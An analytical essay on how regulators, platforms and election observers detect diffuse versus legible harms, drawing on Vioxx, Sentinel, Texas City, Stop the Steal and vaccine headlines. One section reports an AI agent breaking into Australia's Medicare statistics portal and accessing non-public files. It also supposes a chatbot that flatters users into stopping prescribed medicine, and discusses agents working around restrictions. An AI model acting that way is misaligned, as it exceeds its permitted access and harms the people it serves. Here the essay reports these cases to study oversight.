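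American drug withdrawals fit this pattern. David Graham, a safety scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told a Senate committee about the drugs his work had helped to remove (Graham, 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). The harms he listed were acute liver failure, haemolytic anaemia (the destruction of red blood cells), damaged heart valves and strokes in young women, all of which would surprise a doctor in the patients concerned.

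To detect a rise in a common illness, someone has to compare groups. The number of users required, alongside an equal number of similar non-users, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly risks, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For risks of 1.0% and 1.5%, n is about 7,700. A doctor with 20 patients on the drug would need almost 400 years to observe that much use. A large health insurer might need a few months.

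### Vioxx

In May 1999, the FDA approved Vioxx (rofecoxib), a Merck painkiller whose appeal was that it seemed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, testified at the same hearing as Graham that about 5,000 patients had taken it in trials by then, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes (Kweder, 2004, *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D.*). Graham pointed to one Merck trial from before approval that had found a nearly sevenfold risk of heart attack. Both accounts may be accurate, since a small trial can produce a large ratio from a few cases.

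Merck's next large trial, VIGOR, gave about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis either high-dose Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5% of the Vioxx group and 0.1% of the naproxen group, or roughly 20 people and four (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*). Merck said naproxen had protected the heart. VIGOR could not test this because it had no placebo group, which would have meant leaving patients in pain. But to explain the difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, and aspirin, which doctors prescribe to prevent them, prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. Five years after publishing VIGOR, the journal's editors announced in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that the article contained inaccurate data.

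In April 2002 the FDA added the VIGOR findings to the drug's label and advised against long-term use of the high dose. Graham complained that the agency had kept the risk out of the "Warnings" section and that doctors went on prescribing the high dose as often as before.

The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial of whether Vioxx prevented polyps in the bowel. Half of its 2,586 patients took a placebo, so naproxen could not explain any difference between the groups. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* reports that 46 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event (1.50 per 100 patient-years), compared with 26 on placebo (0.78). The gap appeared only after 18 months of treatment. This difference of 20 patients led Merck to withdraw Vioxx at the end of September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

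Doctors' reports contributed almost nothing. Patadia and colleagues searched VigiBase, the World Health Organization's collection of suspected side effects, and found that the first report linking Vioxx to an acute heart attack arrived in the last quarter of 2003. The reports crossed the usual statistical threshold for a warning a year later, in the quarter after the withdrawal. Of the 2,422 heart attacks eventually reported, 93% had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the risk had become public. New reports jumped in 2006 and again in 2008, when nobody was taking the drug. Patadia and colleagues suggest that publicity and lawsuits drove them. (The search terms they list include "acute myocardial infarction" but not plain "myocardial infarction", so they may have overlooked some earlier reports.)

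The number of people Vioxx harmed is much less certain than the fact that it harmed people. Graham gave the senators several estimates for the United States. His own study with the Californian health organisation Kaiser Permanente implied nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. Applying the risks from Merck's two trials gave 88,000 to 139,000. He also cited a cardiologist's estimate of up to 160,000 heart attacks and strokes. He compared these numbers to two to four airliners crashing every week for five years. The comparison works because a plane crash is so legible that no one could have overlooked even the first.

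*Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Lancet, 2005), the Kaiser study, reported that the odds of serious heart disease were 1.59 times as high for patients on Vioxx as for those on celecoxib, a rival drug, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.32. The number of extra cases depends on how far that ratio is above 1, which ranges from 0.10 to 1.32 across the interval, so the data are compatible with a thirteenfold range of harm.

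The largest estimate, a potential 1.3 million extra cases worldwide, appears in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). It comes from multiplying 16 extra events per 1,000 trial patients by 80 million users, and is probably far too high. Patients in the trial were meant to take the drug for three years, while many ordinary users must have taken it for a few weeks. In the British records that Moslemzadeh and colleagues studied, the risk rose only after three months of continuous use.

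### Could anyone have known sooner?

Both groups of researchers searched old medical records to see when the risk would have become visible. Patadia and colleagues used a network of databases covering 30 million people in four European countries. By the third quarter of 2000, four years before a warning appeared in VigiBase, the records showed 4.5 times as many heart attacks during Vioxx use as otherwise. But the method did not correct for other differences between users and non-users. The ratio later settled at around 2, close to APPROVe's result, so the early figure was probably too high.

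Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried two methods on British family doctors' records. The first compared each patient's last three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with earlier periods in the same patient's life, so that fixed traits such as sex or genes cancelled out. Patients had taken Vioxx in 42% of the final periods and 29% of the earlier ones, and the risk would have been clear two years after launch. But use of a new drug grows over time, so a patient is more likely to be taking it in a later period than an earlier one even if it is harmless. The second method avoided this problem by comparing patients with similar people on the same dates. It gave a clear result after three years, in May 2002, one month after the FDA changed the label.

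VIGOR had already raised suspicion of the danger in 2000, so better records would probably not have been the FDA's first warning. The agency lacked a quick way to test Merck's explanation that naproxen protected the heart. Graham's study found no sign of such protection, but it took nearly three years.

Graham and Kweder disagreed about what happened inside the agency. Graham testified that managors had pressed him to soften his conclusion that nobody should take the high dose, and that the office that had approved Vioxx was reluctant to find fault with it. Kweder said colleagues had raised ordinary scientific questions and Graham had revised his conclusions voluntarily. She also argued that smoking, diabetes and high blood pressure affect the risk of heart attack so strongly that studies of medical records are hard to interpret, and that long placebo-controlled trials offered the best evidence.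 She was right that such trials would settle the question, but patients kept taking the drug while the FDA waited, and use in the European network peaked in the first quarter of 2004.

### Sentinel and the Vaccine Safety Datalink

The outcry over Vioxx led Congress in 2007 to order the FDA to build a national system for finding drug risks in health-care data, as *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* recounts. The FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative the next year, and by 2016 its network held data on 178 million health plan members. Sentinel has relied mainly on insurance claims, according to *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system*. A hospital files a claim for a heart attack to get paid, whether or not anyone suspects a drug. But claims contain little about smoking or weight, two of the factors Kweder wanted researchers to rule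 out.

Vaccine monitoring had started earlier. The Vaccine Safety Datalink connects the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with several large health-care organisations, and since 2005 it has followed new vaccines almost in real time. Investigators choose beforehand which illnesses to watch for. As fresh records arrive each week, they compare the number of cases so far with the number they would expect. Anyone who tests every week will eventually see an excess by chance, so the threshold for a warning has to be stricter than in a single study. (Factories use CUSUM charts in a similar way to notice a machine drifting out of adjustment.)

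Investigators tested the method by replaying old data as if it were arriving week by week. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, they easily detected the link between an early rotavirus vaccine and intussusception, a dangerous folding of an infant's bowel. But they already knew about the link, and ordinary reports had been enough to end that vaccine's use in 1999.

In 2008, the Datalink detected a harm that was harder to notice. Many toddlers have a seizure when they run a fever, so a doctor who sees one after a vaccination has little reason to blame the vaccine. The Datalink showed that a new combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox roughly doubled the risk of these seizures compared with two separate injections, adding about one seizure for every 2,300 doses. Because of this finding, federal advisers dropped their preference for the combined vaccine.

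Statistical surveillance has been less successful in other cases. When a new rotavirus vaccine arrived in 2006, doctors' reports showed no overall excess of intussusception but showed cases clustering in the first week after vaccination. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* reports that two Datalink analyses, the later running to February 2010, found no increased risk. A larger study in the Sentinel network eventually found an increase of about 1.5 cases per 100,000 infants given a first dose. Because the illness was rare but struck within days, doctors' reports could hint at a risk that the early Datalink studies were too small to confirm.

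Surveillance has also produced few discoveries without a prior suspicion. According to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence*, a review of more than 2,400 drug-safety warnings from 1986 to 2019 found that only 2.9%, or about 70, rested on population data, and most of those began with a suspicion from somewhere else. Three recent Sentinel studies that searched for unsuspected side effects found none. In a British pilot, researchers reviewed about 500 statistical warnings and dismissed over 400. Some of this is unfair to Sentinel, which did not exist for most of the period and whose three drugs may have had no hidden dangers. But if four out of five leads are false and a person has to check each one, they take a lot of work. On present evidence, these systems are good at testing a suspicion quickly, which is what the FDA needed in 2000, but much less proven at raising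 one.

### More inspections in Gujarat

If inspections find harm that complaints miss, more inspections should find more harm. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), working with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories pollute heavily despite strict rules. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random too.

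The extra inspections improved compliance only slightly. Duflo and colleagues suspected this was because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own choices did. Left to its own judgement, the regulator visited half of the factories less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, the inspections it chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

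The regulator's neglect of half the factories may be a sensible choice rather than a blind spot, even when small violators do most of the damage. Suppose 10 factories out of 100 each emit 50 tonnes above their limit, and the other 90 each emit 10 tonnes above it. The 90 small violators produce 900 excess tonnes, against 500 from the big ones. Yet if a visit ends a factory's excess, visiting a big polluter removes 50 tonnes, while visiting a factory chosen at random removes only 14 on average. Visits are poorly suited to reducing the 900 tonnes, but a cheaper method, such as an automatic meter on every chimney, might work.

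The regulator made good choices given what it knew, but Duflo and colleagues also found that it knew too little about how much each factory polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Random visits are still useful for measuring how much the rarely visited factories emit. A regulator might need a few dozen a year for this, rather than a doubling of all inspections.

The Gujarat experiment is limited evidence about diffuse harm. A factory that exceeds its pollution limit is one actor breaking one rule, so the violation was fairly legible once inspectors arrived with the right equipment. Random visits could have failed there but still work for a harm whose location nobody can guess.

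### A good safety record at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The refinery had had two fatal accidents the year before. At the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP set up an independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker to examine safety at all five of its American refineries.

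The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety, which means preventing injuries such as falls, burns and crushed fingers, from process safety, which means keeping flammable liquids and gases inside the equipment. BP had improved personal safety a good deal, but it "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance", according to the panel's report, which Izundu quoted in the Oil & Gas Journal.

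A refinery manager can understandably mistake a falling injury rate for a falling risk of a major explosion. Minor injuries are frequent enough to show a yearly trend, but major explosions are so rare that years without one are weak evidence of safety. If the risk doubles from one explosion in a century to one in fifty years, the refinery still has an 82% chance of getting through a decade without one, compared with 90% before. The injury rate can fall every year while that risk rises, because measures that prevent minor injuries, such as handrails and gloves, don't stop a corroded pipe from bursting.

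An explosion is a highly legible harm, but the decline before it is diffuse because each postponed repair or faulty gauge may be tolerable on its own. An overseer can track the decline by counting the smaller, more common events that precede disasters, such as minor leaks, overdue equipment checks and ignored alarms. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) called for this kind of monitoring in *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, asking BP's executives to improve incident reporting and adopt new safety indicators.

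The panel started from a disaster, as most case histories do, but it found "material deficiencies" at all five refineries, including the four that had not had a disaster on that scale. A comparison with refineries run by other companies would make the evidence even stronger, as some of them may have had long lists of overdue repairs and no explosion.

### What AI incident reports record

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Three other government systems may also have been affected. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the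 late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

The Medicare breach had a date, a culprit and a list of files, and nobody had to prove that hacking a government portal was wrong. The public still learned of it three months late. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious about the wait, but *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) cites emails and texts that show delays within the Australian government too.

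Gradual effects fit much less easily into records of AI failures. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit group, relies largely on news stories. A typical entry gives a date and names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and whoever was harmed, a format well suited to legible harm. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines incidents more broadly. Its definition allows an incident to be a series of events and includes indirect harm to groups and communities, so a slow harm could qualify. But somebody would still have to notice the series first, and the OECD's monitor also gathers its cases from the news.

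Suppose a chatbot agrees too readily with people who want to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and the share of users who stop each year rises from 1.0% to 1.5%. With a million users, that is 5,000 more people a year. The users are unlikely to complain because they made the decision themselves, and their doctors are used to patients stopping their medication. An incident database would contain no record of the problem until a journalist reported on a patient's death. Other families might then come forward, as happened with Vioxx, and the number of entries would rise sharply even if the chatbot had since improved.

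A count of incidents also lacks a denominator. Ten reported failures could come from a thousand uses or a billion, and a rise from ten to twenty might mean a worse product, more users or more journalists covering it. Incident reports are still a reasonable way to learn about hacked portals, and a striking single case often prompts someone to look for a wider pattern. But a regulator can't conclude from an absence of reports that there is no gradual harm, just as BP couldn't conclude from its injury rate that its pipes were sound.

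AI developers could use their own logs to supply some of the missing information, by reporting how many times per million tasks an agent works around a restriction. They would include the many times when no damage follows, much as a refinery counts small leaks. If the rate doubled from 30 to 60 per million, the count over ten million tasks would rise from 300 to 600. That increase would be far too large to be chance, and it might show up before the next breach.

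Conversation logs are less useful for detecting the patients who stop their medicine, since they do so after the conversation ends. Sentinel works because insurers already record heart attacks for their own purposes. Pharmacies similarly record repeat prescriptions, so researchers could in principle compare chatbot users with similar non-users, given consent and a secure way to link the data. Changes in someone's opinions or friendships are usually not recorded this way, so an overseer would have to ask people about them before they start using the product and again some months later.

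## Judging single posts or the whole flow in content moderation

Social media companies already hold most of the records they need to assess harm, such as what each user posted and how many people looked at it, whereas a drug regulator has to gather its records from hospitals and insurers. But the companies still have to choose a unit of judgment, which could be a post, an account, a network of accounts or everything that one person sees in a month. Most platforms have built their procedures around the post.

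### From rule to appeal

A company's policy staff write a rule, such as a ban on hate speech. Software scans new posts for likely violations, and users flag others. A moderator or a program compares each suspect post with the rule, then leaves it up, removes it or shows it to fewer people. The person who posted it can appeal to another reviewer. A few appeals about Facebook and Instagram reach the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that their owner, Meta, created in 2020. Each step concerns one post and one rule, so the process suits legible harms.

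The easiest way to measure success in moderation is to count removals. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its software had found over 97% before any user flagged it, up from 23.6% when the company first published the figure. Facebook acknowledged that this percentage excludes hate speech it missed. If software caught 97 hateful posts, users flagged three and a million stayed up, the figure would still be 97%.

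Facebook therefore put more weight on prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts that break its rules. Staff label the posts in a random sample of views. If they find a violation in 5 of 10,000 views, prevalence is 0.05%. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring the concentration of nitrogen dioxide in the air. The company counts views because, as it argued in *Hard Questions* (2018), hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than hate speech seen ten times in thirty. YouTube samples views in much the same way to calculate its "Violative View Rate", according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Meta cautions that a small percentage can still mean a large impact. On a site with ten billion views a day, 0.05% would be five million views.

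Sampling views is a form of police-patrol oversight, and it supplies the denominator that counts of AI incidents lack. Prevalence is hard to improve on as a measure of how well a company enforces its own rules. But reviewers still have to label each post as a violation or not, so a permitted post doesn't raise prevalence, no matter how many people see it or how it affects them. A company can also lower prevalence by narrowing a rule, without changing what users see.

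### Decisions made before anyone posts

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar at Stanford, argued in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that regulators and scholars had wrongly pictured moderation as a court system, in which moderators apply laws to one case after another. She thought this led lawmakers to demand more notices, reasons and appeals for individual users. She called the result "accountability theatre", because the most important decisions come before any moderator looks at a post. Users can't appeal against engineers' decisions about which posts the ranking software favours, how easily people can share them and how many people a member can invite to a group.

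Companies also have to decide which mistakes they would rather make. Early in the pandemic, Facebook banned advertisements for masks, and its systems blocked volunteers who were sewing them. A looser filter would have spared the volunteers but let through more sellers of counterfeit masks. Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022) lists similar mistakes, including the removal of a picture of Captain America punching a Nazi because it depicted a Nazi. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) argues that such errors are unavoidable at this scale. A successful appeal restores one volunteer's post but doesn't settle how strict the filter should be.

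Appeals also give a lopsided view of a company's mistakes. In an interview for Hendrix's *The Sunday Show* (2022), Douek cited a quarterly report in which the Oversight Board received 20 appeals from people whose own posts Facebook had removed for every appeal from someone who wanted another person's post removed. She saw no reason to think Facebook was 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. Prendergast had described the same imbalance in complaints to government agencies. In private groups, there may be no complaints at all, because members may be happy to break the rules together.

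Douek proposed that platforms publish annual moderation plans, undergo audits and separate the staff who enforce rules from those in charge of growth or lobbying. She also favored design changes that don't judge individual posts. For example, when Twitter began asking users whether they wanted to read an article before sharing it, 40% more of them opened it.

Kate Klonick, a legal scholar whose work Douek had cited as part of the mistaken picture, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that Douek had drawn that picture from only eight scholarly works, several of which discussed automatic filters, trade-offs and outside pressure at length. The dispute is mostly about who deserves credit for the idea, since Klonick agrees that moderation is a system and that individual appeals often do too little and come too late.

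Klonick's other objections affect what platforms should do. Individual cases are part of the system, and they sometimes reveal a wider fault. Facebook once removed a user's post that was nearly identical to an Al Jazeera post it had left up. The Oversight Board took the case and recommended an independent examination of all Facebook's moderation in Arabic and Hebrew, according to the Dangerous Speech Project. Notices can have some value too. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, nearly half of respondents said they hadn't known the rule they broke. Klonick also warned that audits can end up being just for show as easily as appeals can, and cited research in which watching factory workers more closely led them to hide more. She was most worried by Douek's suggestion that a government agency should oversee the "quality" of moderation, because that standard is undefined and officials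 could use it to control speech.

Klonick is right that appeals and audits can work together, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires both individual appeals and assessments of wider risks. Appeals can point to problems worth investigating, as the Al Jazeera case did, but they don't provide a fair sample of errors. Companies and regulators therefore shouldn't judge how well the system works by the number of successful appeals.

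### Stop the Steal

On the night of the November 2020 US presidential election, pro-Trump activist Kylie Jane Kremer started a Facebook group called Stop the Steal, which spread the false claim that Democrats were stealing the election. When Facebook removed the group two days later, it had more than 360,000 members, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook*. Supporters moved to other groups. On 6 January 2021, a pro-Trump mob stormed the Capitol. A Facebook task force then wrote an internal report on the movement, and BuzzFeed News published the text.

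The task force found that staff had looked at each group or page separately and could take it down only once it exceeded a threshold of violations. Most individual posts and comments did not break a rule. If the threshold were ten violations and 100 groups had eight each, Facebook would record 800 violations and remove none of the groups. When a group exceeded the threshold, a backup group could replace it. Facebook had also classified Stop the Steal differently from the later "Storm the Capitol" events, which made it hard to count violations across the two.

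Adding up violations by movement made the pattern much clearer. Nearly 43% of Stop the Steal groups contained at least five items that Facebook classed as violence or incitement, compared with 0.89% of all its groups on politics and social issues, according to BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20*. Group size may explain part of this 48-fold difference, since larger, busier groups reach five violations sooner, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

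Facebook had rules for networks, but designed them to catch fake accounts. Russian operatives had posted a lot of harmless material during the 2016 election, such as colouring-book pictures of Bernie Sanders, so the company looked for deception instead of offensive content. But most administrators of Stop the Steal groups were real people. The task force concluded that Facebook had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm".

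One widely repeated finding from the report is wrong. BuzzFeed's first story said that 137 "super-inviters" had brought in 67% of the members of the largest Stop the Steal groups. In the full text, 67% is the share of people who joined the movement's groups through an invitation from anyone. The 137 were members of the single largest group who had each invited more than 500 people. Across inviters, 0.3% sent 30% of invitations, while 82% invited fewer than ten people. If those top inviters' invitations succeeded as often as other people's, they accounted for about 20% of all joins (0.30 × 0.67).

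Of the 137 people, 88 also ran other Stop the Steal groups, so the movement certainly had organisers. But it also had many ordinary supporters, and a rule that removed only the organisers would not have affected most of its growth. Facebook's limit of 100 invitations per person per day still allowed the 137 to send 13,700 a day between them.

The task force wrote that it had been "very difficult to know" whether this was a coordinated campaign or free expression by frightened and confused people. Media Matters, a campaigning group that monitors conservative media, found this hard to believe. It had counted at least 34 groups and 39 events by 5 November, and CNN reported nine days later that Stop the Steal pages and groups had 2.5 million followers. Facebook's researchers had warned in August that "mass inviters" were helping the most toxic political groups to grow very fast. So the company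 had good evidence of the movement's size and methods, but much weaker evidence that the movement would end in an attack on the Capitol, which most members presumably weren't planning.

Facebook said the report was not definitive and that the attackers and those who encouraged them were responsible for the violence. NPR's story describes the report as an admission that Facebook "helped incite" the attack, but in the original sentence those words refer to the movements. An analysis by ProPublica and the Washington Post found that Facebook removed fewer political groups between the election and 6 January, but the company denied pulling back.

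The task force compared Stop the Steal with the average political group. This is a weak comparison, because the hard part is distinguishing it from other fast-growing movements that stay peaceful. The task force noted that a human rights campaign might use the same methods to grow. Suppose 5 of 1,000 fast-growing movements turn violent, and a test catches four of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It would flag about 50 peaceful movements along with the four violent ones. Banning all of them would be hard to defend, but slowing their invitations for two weeks might be reasonable.

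Facebook soon tried this when supporters began moving to groups for a proposed "Patriot Party". Staff treated the groups as a network and temporarily restricted those that people joined in large numbers. The Patriot Party never grew as large as Stop the Steal, and the task force credited the lessons learned from that movement. The task force may be right, but the party's leaders had struggled to recruit anyway, and Facebook had not left a similar movement alone for comparison.

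In September 2021 Facebook extended its network takedowns to real users, as Culliford (2021) reported for Reuters. It removed more than 150 pages and groups linked to Querdenken, a German movement against pandemic restrictions, for "coordinated social harm". Facebook's head of security policy defined such campaigns as networks of mostly authentic users who organise to violate its policies systematically, according to DW's *Facebook deletes accounts of German anti-lockdown group*. Staff can therefore add up violations across a network, but a network whose members all follow the rules would still pass. Verfassungsblog's *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (2021) objected that the removals had no legal basis beyond Facebook's own standards. A broader rule that covered compliant networks would strengthen that objection, because people could lose their accounts without breaking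 any other rule themselves.

### Vaccine headlines

The Stop the Steal groups contained many violations that nobody had added up. Other cases may involve hardly any violations. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied one such case in a 2024 Science article that estimated how links on Facebook affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19.

The researchers first measured how persuasive individual headlines were. According to VaccineNation, they showed 8,603 people either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked, and asked about their willingness to be vaccinated before and after. A single false item lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 10,122 people and 90 widely shared articles about vaccines. Other participants rated the articles' headlines for qualities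 such as plausibility, familiarity and political slant. The only quality that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it implied that the vaccine was bad for people's health. Once the researchers accounted for this, whether the headline was false made no significant difference.

The next step was to extend these results from 130 headlines to the 13,206 vaccine links that Facebook users had shared widely in the first three months of 2021. The researchers used ratings from ordinary people and language software to predict the effect of each link, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). They then combined each prediction with Facebook's count of views. Averaged over the platform's roughly 233 million American users, the calculation is

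effect per user = effect per view × number of views ÷ number of users.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views. Multiplying those views by the first experiment's average effect of 1.5 percentage points and dividing by 233 million users gives about 0.06 points per user. The published estimate, which uses a separate prediction for each link, is 0.05. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports an estimate of 2.28 points for unflagged links that were sceptical of the vaccine, which is 46 times as much. A flagged link had more effect per view, so the unflagged links must have had more than 46 times as many views, or over 400 million.

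One Chicago Tribune story, which had 54.9 million views, reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after receiving the vaccine and that officials were investigating why. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline suggested the vaccine was to blame, and most people who see a headline never open the article. A moderator checking the story for false statements would have had no reason to remove it.

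The ratio of 46 is less certain than the general finding. The researchers predicted the effects of about 99% of the links instead of testing them. Multiplying by views also assumes that a person's tenth alarming headline is as persuasive as the first, which probably exaggerates the effect of the stories people saw most often. If the true effect of the unflagged links were only a quarter of the estimate, it would still be more than ten times that of the flagged ones. But the data covered only links. Photos, videos and plain text may contain a larger share of outright falsehoods, so the ratio for everything on Facebook could be much lower.

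The outcome was also only an intention, which people stated in a survey just after reading a headline. Experiments have found effects of different sizes, and *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* found no drop in intentions after people read anti-vaccine headlines. In an interview for Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen roughly estimated that about 3 million more people might have been vaccinated without the sceptical content. This is lower than 2.3% of 233 million users, or 5.4 million, presumably because it allows for people who don't act on their intentions.

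Facebook showed flagged links to fewer people, so the estimate of 0.05 points describes the harm that remained after moderation and does not show that fact-checking was useless. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and let users add notes to misleading posts instead. If flagged links had received ten times as many views in 2021 without fact-checkers, their effect would have been about 0.5 points, still less than a quarter of the effect of the unflagged links. This calculation leaves out any extra false stories that publishers might produce without fact-checking. Ending the programme also makes the study harder to repeat with recent American data, since it relied on fact-checkers' labels to identify the flagged links.

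User notes can add missing context to an accurate report, which is an advantage for stories like the Tribune's. Allen has argued that this kind of crowdsourced checking works surprisingly well. Removing such a story would be much harder to justify, because the public sometimes needs to hear about unexplained illness after a vaccination, as with the early rotavirus vaccine. A platform that hid every discouraging story would also hide early news of a real danger, and people who found out might distrust both the platform and the vaccine.

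The formula is also harder to apply where people disagree about what counts as harm. Most doctors would agree that fewer vaccinations during the pandemic meant more deaths, so the researchers had a reasonable measure of harm. If a company like Meta applied the formula to political news, it would have to decide which changes in people's votes were harmful, and few people would want it to make that decision.

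### Choosing a unit

Facebook has used most of the possible units of analysis in its own research. In 2019 an employee created a test account for an invented conservative mother named Carol Smith and had it follow mainstream pages such as Fox News. Within a week, the site was recommending a page about the QAnon conspiracy theory. The test examined the whole feed, including recommendations, which checking individual posts for violations would not reveal. A proper audit would need many such accounts with different interests, since one account can't show how common the problem is.

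In another study, Facebook divided its American users into 638 segments and found that ten of them produced half of all vaccine-hesitant content, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). Within the most resistant segments, a few dozen people produced half of such content. Outsiders seldom see this kind of research. The D.C. Office of the Attorney General (2024) obtained about twenty internal studies on vaccine content, but only after going to court to defend its authority to investigate.

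| Unit | What it can reveal | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A post that breaks a rule by itself | Passing posts that do harm only in total; removing posts that are harmless in context |
| Account | Repeated violations, or a few people who produce much of the material | Punishing people for being prolific; overlooking thousands who each do a little |
| Network | Shared organisers, backup groups and unusual growth | Punishing members for what others did; mistaking a protest for a plot |
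| Feed | Everything one person receives, including recommendations | Generalising from a few unusual users; blaming the software for what people sought out; intruding on privacy |
| Population | The total change from a baseline | Blaming the platform for a change with other causes; finding a harm without knowing which posts contributed |

A platform can look for harm at one level, such as the whole network, and act at another, such as a single group or post. Staff who noticed Stop the Steal growing across the network could have limited how many members any new group gained in a day, without judging what anyone had written. Facebook could have shown the line about the uncertain cause of the doctor's death beside the headline. Mild measures like these can rest on broad and uncertain evidence because mistakes do little damage and are easy to reverse. A company should still have to identify the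 rule a person broke before it deletes their post or bans them.

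## How election observers reach a verdict, and how cheating moves out of their sight

Election observers can't discard a ballot or fine a broadcaster, so nearly all their influence comes from a public verdict on the whole election. To reach that verdict, they have to weigh stuffed ballot boxes against faulty voter rolls and slanted news, so their verdicts are good evidence of how much each kind of harm matters to them.

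### From invitation to verdict

A mission needs an invitation from the government whose election it will judge. *International Election Observation* (Bordewich, Davis-Roberts and Carroll) sets out the other conditions that observer organisations agreed at the United Nations in 2005. Observers should have access to every stage of the election and to people on all sides, travel where they like and publish whatever they find. A mission that doesn't get these terms has grounds to leave. Missions also need time. Kelley (2012), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, recounts that the Organization of American States declined to observe a Venezuelan election in 2004 because the invitation came only two weeks beforehand.

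A well-equipped mission sends specialists weeks ahead to study the electoral law, the voter roll and candidate registration. Media analysts time each party's news coverage and note whether it is friendly. On polling day a larger group of short-term observers travels between polling stations, fills in the same checklist at each one and watches some of the counts. The mission usually announces its verdict within a day or two. A longer report with recommendations follows, often months later.

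Missions between 1975 and 2004 averaged 80 observers on polling day and 24 days in the country, according to Kelley. These figures are old, and missions varied widely, but the averages give a sense of scale. Suppose the 80 observers work in pairs, and each pair spends half an hour at each of ten polling stations. Together they watch 200 hours of voting. If the country has 10,000 stations open for 12 hours each, that is one six-hundredth of the total. The 24 days are less than 2% of a four-year term, during which a government can appoint judges, license broadcasters and redraw districts.

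The sample of polling stations that observers visit isn't random either. *Bias in the eye of beholder?* (Mochtak, Drnovsky and Lesschaeve, 2022) cites earlier research in which observers disproportionately visited urban stations at the expense of remote ones.

### Stuffed boxes and faulty voter rolls

Kelley's work is the most direct test of whether an overseer's verdicts favour legible harms. Her team collected data on 1,324 national elections from 1975 to 2004, about a third of which had observers. They coded more than 40,000 pages of documents from over 600 missions, and used the US State Department's human rights reports to compare observed elections with unobserved ones. Some organisations were reluctant to help. A staff member at one told Kelley by phone that she was holding the report Kelley wanted, but had been told to say it did not exist (Kemp (2012), in *International Election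 Monitoring*).

Kelley coded each mission's overall verdict separately from the problems it reported. More than half of the observed elections had a moderate or high level of problems, and even a moderate level meant serious irregularities. Yet observers judged only a little over a fifth of elections unacceptable, even when Kelley used the verdict of the strictest mission present. Observers therefore often reported serious problems without rejecting the election.

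Kelley found that observers were much more likely to give a negative verdict when cheating was overt and happened around polling day than when the problems were administrative or came earlier. She calls this subtlety bias. The ACE Project, an online encyclopaedia on running elections, accepts the finding but points out that the bias is hard to separate from a deliberate decision to give some parts of an election more weight.

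Two invented elections show why. In one, party workers put 300 false ballots into the box at each of 100 polling stations, which adds 30,000 votes to the government's lead. In the other, the voter roll omits 125,000 people in areas that lean towards the opposition. If 60% of them would have voted, and 70% of those for the opposition, the opposition loses 52,500 votes and the government loses 22,500, which also adds 30,000 to the government's lead.

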